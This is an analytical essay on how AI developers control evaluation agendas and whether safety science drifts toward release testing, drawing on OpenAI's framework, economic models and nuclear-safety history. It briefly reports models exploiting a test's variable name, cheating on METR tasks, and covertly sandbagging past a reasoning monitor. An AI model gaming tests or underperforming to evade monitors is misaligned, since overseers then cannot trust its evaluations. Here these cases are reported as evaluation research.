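# Developer control over AI evaluation agendas and the drift away from safety science

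## What an evaluation agenda is and how it can drift

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well the protections around it work. In the simplest kind, a tester asks the model a few hundred questions and counts the right answers. In newer evaluations, the tester gives the model tools and a computer and records whether it finishes a long task, such as breaking into a simulated network. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run such tests before a release and use the results to decide whether to go ahead and with what safeguards.

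An evaluation agenda is the set of questions a testing programme investigates and the order in which it takes them. For the leading models, the developer largely sets that agenda and usually also decides who else may test the model, for how long, and what the public gets to read. Critics worry that this control makes evaluation serve release decisions and displaces open research into how AI systems fail. Defenders answer that developers know their models best, and that whether to release a powerful model is itself among the most serious safety questions.

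### From a test to a release

OpenAI publishes enough about its process for an outsider to trace how it handled one model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. The rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions.

The process starts with a choice of risks. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), new compared with what the tools of 2021 allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The requirement that harm be measurable excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. OpenAI puts these in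 a separate group, "Research Categories", and promises to develop better tests for them.

Each tracked capability gets two thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model is "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known threat. It is "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole job without a human. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well.

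Nobody can ethically test whether a novice could build a weapon, so OpenAI uses indirect tests. It runs automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. It can also order slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or probing by experts, to check the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra took four tests of laboratory know-how at the High level. OpenAI based the pass marks on the performance of human experts, in one case a panel of twelve.

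| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column gives adjusted scores because Astra's training makes it refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge. Astra passed two of the four thresholds on the unadjusted scores and three on the adjusted ones. OpenAI chose the more careful reading, using the adjusted scores and treating the model as High as a precaution.

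The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for further investigation. Another report covers the safeguards, and the group makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and may do so without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI then publishes a system card, the report that accompanies a model and includes its evaluation results, leaving out whatever it thinks it must for safety or to protect intellectual property.

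Evaluation agendas can change quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Before the launch, OpenAI added that only a group of testers would at first get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The system card, published less than four weeks after the first announcement, concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Midway through those weeks, OpenAI also decided to revise the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described controls that begin during research and continue through internal use, well before any public release.

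### Two questions about one danger

The last few paragraphs mostly describe release evaluation, which is the testing a developer does to decide whether, when or with what safeguards it may release a model. Safety science is research into how AI systems fail and how to measure or prevent those failures, whether or not a release depends on the answer. For example, OpenAI used four tests to decide whether a model crossed its biology threshold, which is a release question. Whether such tests predict what people could really do is a scientific question, and it stays open however many models pass or fail.

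*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks in a working lab that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. By contrast, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%.

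So few people finished in either group of the laboratory trial that it could easily have missed a real benefit, so it does not show that the models were harmless. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical one about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and the AI group got further on nearly every intermediate step. The models are also well over a year old. The trial does establish that a high score on a biology test does not guarantee success at the laboratory bench, which matters for every threshold based on such tests.

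In practice the two sorts of work overlap. OpenAI noted in the Astra system card that further laboratory studies might change its biology classification, so the science can directly affect releases. Release testing also produces scientific findings. In one protein-binding test, the model had to pick the working candidates from a set of five without being told how many there were. Some interim versions inferred from a variable name containing "single_true" in the test environment that there was only one. OpenAI published the flaw and retired the test.

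The funders of the laboratory trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. The forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but no authority over the trial's design. We therefore learn little from knowing who paid for a study, and it is better to ask who controlled each part of it.

### Six points of control

Six choices shape any evaluation. For tests of unreleased models, they fall by default as follows.

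1. The question: the developer. OpenAI takes outside advice, but its own Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of possible harm from which the tests follow.
2. The evaluator: the developer. OpenAI's policy is to bring in outsiders to test a tracked capability if it judges that a release warrants it. The Frontier Model Forum, describing its members' practice, likewise has developers choosing when and how deeply to involve assessors.
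3. The money: mostly the developer. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company explains that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that no payment depends on the result.
4. Access and time: the developer, because nobody else has the model. This holds even for governments. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body, could not complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring when it works as an agent, and noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.
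5. Interpretation: the developer, wherever the result feeds a release decision. Outside evaluators may draw their own conclusions, but the company decides what weight to give them.
6. Publication: the developer, for anything learned from a model that is not yet public. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released require evaluators to obtain its written approval before they publish. The company describes this as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators have published reports after going through it.

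*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, across the field, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Outside evaluators have begun to push back with AEF-1, a voluntary standard on minimum conditions.

Kinds of evaluation also differ in who controls these six points. In an in-house evaluation, the developer controls all of them. In a commissioned evaluation, an outside organisation does the testing, but the developer sets the scope, grants access and usually pays. An evaluation is fully independent when the evaluator chooses the question, gets its funding from someone other than the developer, draws its own conclusions and can publish without anyone's permission.

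Ordinary usage is looser than this. OpenAI calls work "independent" when outside teams use their own methods on early versions of a model, even though the approval clause gives the company control over publication. One organisation can also have two roles. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, supplied the virology questions that OpenAI runs in-house and separately tested Astra before release. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes this blurring between writing a test and running it. It distinguishes four ways a test can be developed: by a government, by a contractor hired by a government, by a third party with a grant, or by the company alone.

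Full independence can limit an evaluator's access. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders may have the credibility that companies lack, but they often don't have the companies' inside access.

### The case for leaving it with the developer

A good deal can be said for developer control, beginning with the fact that AI models are hard to test well. Results depend on the "harness", the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and second attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives some idea of how much. When the UK institute let models process ten times as much text on a hacking exercise, performance rose by up to 59%. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours; after reviewers threw out the successes that came from cheating, the figure fell to about 6.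 A tester who does not know the model can easily be wrong by a factor of two. (METR is an outside organisation, though, so the example also shows that outsiders can get this right.)

Security is another reason. Serious tests of biological or hacking ability often need a version of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and each additional organisation with access to that version increases the risk of a leak. Most outsiders also lack the resources for some experiments. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to see what a malicious user might achieve. It asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat the work, and changed the procedure in response to their comments. The Frontier Model Forum adds that few people understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity. A company that releases models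 every few months cannot always wait for these experts to become available.

Questions about release are also questions about safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. It cited Astra's early cybersecurity results and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluation tied closely to a company's decisions can halt work in this way, which a journal article seldom does.

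These arguments are good reasons for developers to run many of the tests, and to run them first. They are much weaker reasons for developers to decide alone which questions count, or to approve what others write beyond checking for dangerous or secret details. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own criteria. They point to a conflict of interest, since the same company pursues capability, speed and market share while judging whether a model is safe enough, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

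### What would count as drift

Agenda drift is a lasting shift of effort from safety science to questions that serve the sponsor's programme. The shift has to last through several releases, so a team that drops its research for six weeks before a launch and then returns to it has not drifted. There also has to be an earlier state to compare with, so a company that never did much safety science has a narrow agenda rather than a drifting one. Effort means staff time, computing power and money, for which a count of published papers is only a rough substitute. If safety science and release testing both grow but release testing grows faster, the share of safety science falls even though its total has risen. That is weaker evidence of drift, so anyone who reports the share should report the totals too.

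Control is also different from drift, because a developer could control all six points and still give long-range research a steady share of its budget for years.

The most direct sign of drift would be the share of evaluation effort tied to releases, but only the developers have those records. Outsiders can more easily find out who can add a question to the agenda and whether anyone outside the release team can keep it there. They can also check whether work on long-term questions continues through a year with many launches, and whether a developer publishes results that make its own model or methods look bad.

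On those last two signs, Astra's system card is evidence against drift, though it is only one document. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, was one of OpenAI's Research Categories in 2025, and the company was still working on it in the busy summer of 2026. On one set of questions, researchers told Astra to underperform and hide it. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, whereas it had caught nearly all of them for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably, and published that conclusion.

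Still, a reader of the card cannot know what OpenAI left out. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings. Continued work on sandbagging is also weak evidence against drift, because a model that fakes its test results undermines release evaluation, so a release programme has good reason to keep studying it. A better test would be whether work continues on questions that have no bearing on the next launch, such as whether anyone repeats the laboratory trial on each new generation of models when the biology safeguards will stay in place regardless.

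## Models of how a sponsor's control shapes research

Research that has no bearing on the next launch can decline even if nobody decides against it. Economists and philosophers of science have modelled three ways this can happen. Staff put their effort into the work their managers judge them on. Sponsors give money and access to researchers whose methods already suit them. Whoever controls the flow of information passes on only some of the true results. None of these models requires anyone to fake anything. We can use them to learn what would have to be true for an AI company's agenda to drift and what traces the drift would leave, but not whether it has drifted.

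### Effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop whatever the tests miss, such as curiosity and clear writing. The paper shows that the critics can be right even if the tests are accurate and the teachers respond strongly to money.

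In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills (t₁) and higher-order thinking (t₂). The school sees only a noisy measure of the work on basic skills, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error. It pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α₁ for each unit of x. The bonus that leaves the school and the teacher best off together is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much more burdensome one task becomes when the teacher does more of the other. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the noise in the measure.

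Most of the argument is in the numerator. Take some invented numbers: both tasks are worth 1, and the measure has no noise. If the tasks do not compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If the two are equal, it falls to zero, and the school should pay a flat wage although it can measure basic skills perfectly. Any bonus would pull the teacher away from the work that the school cannot see. (If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than usual.)

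Release evaluation resembles basic skills in this example because it has a deadline, often a pass mark, and a decision at the end. A study of why a test misleads may take a year and find nothing. If managers judge a team mainly by whether its release reports arrive on time, the team will put more of its time into those reports, even if the managers sincerely want the study too. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose weakening the reward for the visible task, restricting the activities that compete with the neglected one, or splitting the jobs so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. At an AI company, splitting the jobs would mean having a research group that nobody can assign to launch work.

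A release schedule can do the same damage without any bonuses. A hypothetical evaluation team of 20 people who each work 48 weeks a year has 960 person-weeks. If each release takes 60 person-weeks of testing and testing comes first, research gets whatever time is left.

| Releases a year | Person-weeks on testing | Person-weeks left for research | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 720 | 75% |
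| 8 | 480 | 480 | 50% |
| 12 | 720 | 240 | 25% |
| 16 | 960 | 0 | 0% |

The team in the bottom row does no research, even though no manager cut the research budget. But this result assumes that the number of staff and the person-weeks each release takes stay fixed. If the company automates its testing until a release takes 20 person-weeks, twelve releases again leave 75% of the time for research. If it hires ten more people instead, research returns to its earlier 720 person-weeks, though that is now only 50% of the total. More frequent releases therefore reduce research time only if they outpace hiring and automation. However, the table overstates how much research a busy team can do, because it treats all weeks as interchangeable. Twelve releases a year means about one a month, while the laboratory trial of AI-assisted novices by Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks at the bench.

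Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on the employer wanting both tasks done. The distortion harms such an employer, who therefore has a reason to fix it once they notice it. If a company's leaders do not much value safety science, the company already has the agenda it wants and there is no distortion to explain. Splitting the jobs would only show the leaders which one to cut. In that case, the model is more useful with the public as the employer and the developer as the teacher.

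Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, do something close to this for AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. A designer acting for society decides how much each test item counts towards the total score, and a developer then spends money on whatever raises the total. For a benchmark with a single item, the best weight is

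v* = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily the developer's spending improves it, s is the noise in the measurement, and r is the developer's dislike of risk. Suppose that w and x are both 1. With little noise (rs = 0.25), the best weight is 0.8. With a lot of noise (rs = 4), it is 0.2. So even a designer who cares only about the public would give a valuable but noisy item a quarter of the weight of an equally valuable clean one.

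By this reasoning, critics cannot treat the small role of some important safety questions in a release decision as proof of a developer's bad faith, because the tests for those questions are very noisy. But Haupt and colleagues take the noise as given, whereas much of safety science aims to reduce it. Their formula is a reason to leave a bad test out of the score, but not a reason to avoid funding a better one. They also applied their scheme to a widely used collection of test items, using workers' wishes for AI as the measure of social value, and found that the items seldom involved the kinds of work that workers wanted improved. They acknowledge that this measure leaves out safety.

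Reputation could correct the neglect of safety science if customers or regulators were able to judge a company's work on it, because the neglected task would then have its own measure. Competition is less promising, since it helps only if firms compete on the neglected task itself. In *Bonus Culture*, Benabou and Tirole (2016) model firms that compete for talented staff. They find that this competition raises performance pay and shifts effort away from long-term investment and risk management, and that the losses can be larger than under a single dominant employer.

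If the multitask account is right, research hours should fall when launches bunch together, and fall most where the same people do both research and launch work. A developer could check this against its own timesheets. If separate research groups lost just as much time in busy years, a better explanation would be that leadership had other priorities.

### Funding the methods that suit the sponsor

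A sponsor can also change a field without changing how anyone in it works. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with a class of heart drugs. An irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, and in the 1970s cardiologists began to ask whether drugs that steadied the heartbeat would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make matters worse, and Lown's group judged them by whether patients died. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped. Their trials took days or weeks, while survival trials took years and cost far more.

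Drug companies looking for academic partners went to Morganroth and Winkle. They didn't need to persuade Morganroth, who used the same methods before and after receiving their money. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled the contracts. The researchers who kept their funding published a great deal, wrote the textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the quick measure became standard even among scientists without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial reported that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. By one estimate that Holman and Bruner cite, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

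Holman and Bruner built a simulation to show that events like these can happen even if the money does not influence any researcher, consciously or not. Twenty simulated scientists compare giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, with withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each scientist runs between 50 and 100 trials a round, shares the results with colleagues, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their methods differ, however, so the drug looks better in some laboratories than in others. From time to time a scientist leaves, and the replacement copies the methods of an existing member, most likely a productive one.

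A company then gives extra trials to every scientist whose method favors the drug by more than a set margin. Although the scientists ignore who pays them, the community becomes less likely to settle on the right answer, and its chances fall further as the company spends more. This happens because the funded scientists have more data to share and train more of the newcomers. If everyone starts with the same method, the company has nobody to select and its money has no such effect.

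Selection can quickly change the mix of research, as another invented example shows. Ten evaluation groups begin with equal capacity, five doing release-focused testing and five doing open-ended research. In each funding round, the release-focused groups grow by 50% and the others stay the same size.

| After round | Release-focused capacity | Open-ended capacity | Release-focused share |
|---|---|---|---|
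| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 60% |
| 2 | 11.25 | 5.0 | 69% |
| 3 | 16.9 | 5.0 | 77% |

After three rounds, the release-focused groups have about 77% of the field's capacity, although no group has changed its subject. The open-ended groups do as much work as they did at the start, but they lose influence over students, standards and the general idea of what an evaluation is. If an independent funder let the open-ended groups grow by 20% a round, the release-focused share after three rounds would be 66%.

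The effect of independent funding depends largely on how the funder chooses whom to support. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their simulation and tested two funding rules. When the agency funded every scientist above a certain level of productivity, the community did worse than with no agency, because the company's money had helped the scientists it favoured reach that level. When the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity, the community did much better. A similar threshold would cause the same problem in the invented example. A foundation that funded any group at least 25% larger than at the start would give all its money to the release-focused groups from the first round on.

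AI evaluation probably meets the main condition for selection, since it is a young field with many competing methods. Quick written tests, used in place of laboratory trials, are the field's counterpart to the heartbeat measure, and developers with launch dates to meet have an obvious reason to prefer them.

But choosing tests for speed would not reliably favour the sponsor. The quick biology tests suggested more danger from GPT-6 Astra than the slow laboratory trial had found in older models. Selecting for speed could make models look more dangerous than they are, though it would still shift the agenda towards whatever can be finished before a release.

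The simulation's scientists also never check their methods against a better one, which is one way real fields correct themselves. The cardiologists eventually did, and industry-funded researchers played leading roles in the trial that exposed the drugs. In AI, an industry body helped pay for the laboratory trial, so sponsors do sometimes fund the slow method. Competition between sponsors would preserve variety if they wanted different things, but developers who all need an answer before launch want much the same thing, and adding more of them increases the pressure for quick answers.

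Outsiders can test for selection by checking whether the groups that get early access and contracts already used fast, release-friendly methods, and whether groups that change their methods later lose access, as Winkle did. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) takes this approach in a neighbouring field, measuring how far technology firms invest repeatedly in particular researchers. An equivalent study of AI evaluators would need their contracts and access records from before and after developers began funding them.

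### Sharing only some of the true results

Even a healthy research community can leave the public misinformed if someone chooses which of its findings people hear about. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) model this in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, with the tobacco industry in mind. In the 1950s the industry sent doctors, journalists and officials a pamphlet highlighting independent research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer.

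In the model, a group of scientists compares an old treatment, known to work half the time, with a new one that in fact works slightly more often. They run tests, share their results and gradually learn that the new treatment is better. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every study and forwards only the ones in which the new treatment did badly. These studies are all real, and the scientists who ran them did nothing wrong.

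A sponsor can find plenty of honest but misleading studies to forward to policymakers. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of honest studies will show it failing more often than it succeeds. A community of twenty scientists then produces around five misleading studies a round. Weatherall and colleagues found that under many such conditions, the scientists became sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly sure of the opposite.

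They describe the average change in a policymaker's belief as a tug of war:

belief next round = Y_P × Y_S × belief this round

Belief here means the policymakers' confidence in the better treatment. Y_S, the scientists' influence on that confidence, is always above 1, and Y_P, the propagandist's influence, is always below 1. If Y_S times Y_P is below 1, confidence falls every round, so a longer scientific debate does more harm. If the product is above 1, the propagandist can slow the rise in confidence but not reverse it.

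Large studies weaken the propagandist more than almost anything else. With 100 patients, the share of misleading studies falls from 26% to about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. The propagandist is also weaker when the treatments differ more or when policymakers consult more scientists. Adding scientists often does not help if policymakers still listen to the same number, because the extra studies mainly give the propagandist more to choose from.

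In another version of the model, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones. The best tactic is to make each study tiny. A propagandist who can afford 1,000 observations could run 1,000 studies of one patient each, publish the roughly 450 failures, and make the new treatment look useless. A single study of all 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the treatment, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish. Running studies also costs money, so forwarding other people's is often more effective.

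Selective reporting can slow policymakers' learning even when no one intends to mislead them. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who fairly reported one study from each side every round. The policymakers still reached the truth, but much more slowly than when they saw all the evidence.

Some of this applies easily to AI. A developer that runs many small tests on an unreleased model and chooses which to publish is in the same position as the propagandist who runs studies, whatever its motives. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) show how hard it is for outsiders to detect this kind of selection. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study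 of a measure that failed, so they cannot tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first that worked. They think it more likely that earlier attempts had failed.

The model assumes that policymakers take every study at face value, which fits AI less well. Real officials know that companies have interests and can discount what they hear. They could do this much better if developers published a list of planned tests in advance, because a missing result would then look like bad news. Only with such a list could reputation reverse the effect, by giving a developer with a reputation to protect a reason to publish unfavorable results too.

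In the other direction, policymakers in the model always hear from some scientists whom the propagandist cannot silence. Before an AI model is released, nobody can test it without the developer's permission, so the honest pull, Y_S, may be very weak. It recovers after release, when academics and rivals can run their own tests. Rivals have a strong incentive to publish each other's failures, but not to publish findings that would embarrass the whole industry.

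Selective sharing can distort rates, such as how often a model cheats, because small samples give varying results to pick from. It works poorly on demonstrations, because if one outside team shows that a model can break into a well-defended network, favourable studies can't refute it. The likeliest sign of selective sharing would therefore be a gap between the rates developers publish before release and the rates outsiders measure afterwards on the same version of the model, with the widest gaps on the smallest tests.

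A sponsor can mislead by choosing which subjects are studied, even if it publishes every result. Weatherall and colleagues give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry supported this sound and important work because it gave people something other than cigarettes to blame. O’Connor and Freeborn (2025) analyse this tactic in *Industrial Distraction* and stress that the research involved is accurate and often of high quality. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a version of it in research on online misinformation, where Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of how to nudge users, drawing attention away from the design of the platforms. Of all the mechanisms here, this is the closest to control over an evaluation agenda. Checking each published result for errors would not reveal the bias, because it lies in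 the choice of questions.

### A simulation of a captured evaluator

The models described so far either have no evaluator or have one with no business interests. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when the organisation that ranks AI models starts selling services to the companies it ranks. They call this evaluator capture.

Their simulated market has six fictional developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. The developers divide their budgets between research and development, safety, and product work, and customers choose among them partly by their scores on up to 13 benchmarks. Decisions for developers, investors and the regulator are made by fixed rules in some runs and by language models in others.

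In the captured version, a developer can pay the evaluator to enter a benchmark several times in a round, and only its best score counts. This raises scores by luck alone, because the best of ten equally good attempts is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the typical one. Developers that pay also see early how new benchmarks award points. Some developers get a larger allowance for entries from a parent company.

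Dave and colleagues ran the rule-based version with 30 random starting points and the language-model version with only two. They compared each captured run with an ordinary run from the same starting point. The results of the language-model runs follow.

| Change under capture | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share of Apex, the developer that starts out safest | +0.069 | +0.093 | +0.081 |
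| Share of Apex's budget spent on safety | −0.022 | −0.022 | −0.022 |
| Mean safety across all developers | −0.009 | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| Gap between scores and customer satisfaction | +0.011 | +0.008 | +0.010 |
| Market concentration | −0.019 | −0.039 | −0.029 |

Apex gained about eight percentage points of the market while spending slightly less of its budget on safety, and safety across the industry barely changed. This did not match the hypothesis Dave and colleagues drew from the rule-based version, that capture would shift customers towards developers that invest in safety. They attribute Apex's gain to its ability to make use of the extra entries. They may be right, but three of its rivals had larger allowances for buying them, and two runs are too few to be sure. The two versions also gave different results on whether capture concentrates the market. Concentration rose by 0.041 in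 the rule-based runs, a difference that chance could easily produce, and fell in both language-model runs.

The wider gap between scores and satisfaction is the only result that follows directly from the design. If customers see only the best of several attempts, scores will overstate how well the product performs. The fall in safety is too small, and comes from too few runs, to support a claim that captured evaluators make AI less safe.

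The simulation also leaves out the forces most likely to discipline an evaluator, which are competition from rivals and the risk of losing its reputation by selling favours. With either, customers might stop trusting the inflated scores, and developers would have less reason to pay for them. The simulation omits the private tests that companies use to decide on releases, and it represents safety research only as a line in the budget, so it is much more relevant to public rankings than to agenda drift.

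The sale of extra attempts is at least easy to check for in real rankings. Dave and colleagues point to Meta, which privately tested 27 model variants on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. They cite earlier simulations in which testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. If a ranking site published every attempt, anyone could work out how much of a company's lead came from extra attempts.

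## Historical cases of research reshaped to serve a flagship programme

Models leave out most of what happens in a real organisation, where managers must balance budgets and often have good reasons for their cuts. We can follow such decisions over several years in three public research programmes: the American push for a breeder reactor in the 1960s and 1970s, NASA's 2005 plan to return to the Moon, and Europe's Human Brain Project. Each was a flagship programme, the one project to which an organisation subordinates its other work. In each case, managers cut research that the flagship did not immediately need.

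### The breeder reactor and the cooling problem

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power. One of its offices, the Division of Reactor Development and Technology, funded new reactor designs and reactor safety research, much of it at government laboratories such as Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho. The AEC's regulatory staff decided whether a power plant was safe enough to license, but they controlled no research money, as Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) explains. They had to ask the division for any experiment they wanted.

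Milton Shaw, an engineer from the navy's reactor programme, took over the division in late 1964. His main project was the breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses by turning the common form of uranium into plutonium. Experts expected uranium to run short, and a working breeder promised almost unlimited electricity. The AEC's commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them badly wanted one.

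Light-water reactors, the ordinary kind of nuclear power plant, were meanwhile growing quickly in size. In 1963 a New Jersey utility announced a plant of 515 megawatts, and within two years manufacturers were designing plants of 1,000. If a cooling pipe breaks in a reactor that large, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay goes on heating about a hundred tons of fuel. Unless an emergency system floods the core within a minute or so, the fuel can melt through the steel vessel around it and then through the concrete below. Every large plant therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at anything near full size.

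The Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), planned for Idaho, was supposed to fill part of this gap. Operators would run a small reactor, break a pipe, hold back the cooling water and record what the melting fuel did. Construction began in October 1964, with the test planned for the winter of 1968. When the project was about a tenth complete, Shaw stopped the work, arguing that unreliable parts would spoil the results. In 1967 the AEC also changed the experiment's purpose to testing whether emergency cooling worked and whether the computer programs that regulators relied on could predict its behaviour. This turned an open-ended experiment into a check on the tools of licensing, the nuclear equivalent of release evaluation.

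Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the present US nuclear regulator, found that the regulatory staff considered the change essential because they had plants to license and needed to know about emergency cooling. But the new plan dropped the study of what happens when the cooling fails. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviewed plants for the AEC, had urged research into melted cores and into designs that could withstand a meltdown. The regulatory staff also wanted the design study, but Shaw's division ignored the appeals.

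Money was also short. The Bureau of the Budget, looking for savings during the Vietnam War, refused the increases that the AEC wanted, and Shaw chose to protect the breeder. According to Walker, spending on light-water safety research fell by roughly a quarter, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. The budget for breeder safety grew, though only to $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in fiscal 1970. Because both budgets counted as safety research, the total showed only part of the shift from reactors that utilities were about to switch on to a type still in development.

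Robert Gillette, a reporter for the journal *Science*, found that from 1965 to 1968 the AEC diverted or left unspent $12 million of the money Congress had appropriated for reactor safety. That was 8.5% of the total, which implies that Congress appropriated about $141 million over the four years, or $35 million a year. Primack and von Hippel (1974), who plainly sympathise with Shaw's critics, report Gillette's figure in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, but it is consistent with Walker's more neutral account.

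LOFT fell years behind schedule. Construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970, and by early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main tests before late 1974. Idaho's scientists blamed Shaw, who demanded parts of such high quality that some suppliers refused to bid, while Shaw blamed the contractor, Phillips Petroleum. Walker thinks that Phillips managed the project badly, that the redesign and the quality rules added to the delay, and that tight budgets may not have been the main cause. We therefore cannot attribute the whole delay to the breeder. The link to the breeder is clearer for the smaller experiments, because the AEC suspended or ended several for lack of money and the Idaho contractor laid off researchers.

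Shaw had a serious argument for these choices. He believed that high engineering standards and reliable backup systems would prevent a meltdown, and that studying each moment of an accident that would never happen was a waste of money. Reactor manufacturers went further, telling the AEC that its research was too slow to be useful, focused on very unlikely accidents, and was unnecessary because their plants were already safe.

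In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a model reactor with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant. They heated the core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the same break. The model had one cooling loop, while real plants have two to four, so water in a real plant might have reached the core by another route. But the computer programs had failed to predict the result, and the AEC was using such programs to approve plants. The tests were part of the redirected LOFT programme, so research tied to licensing produced the most awkward finding of the period.

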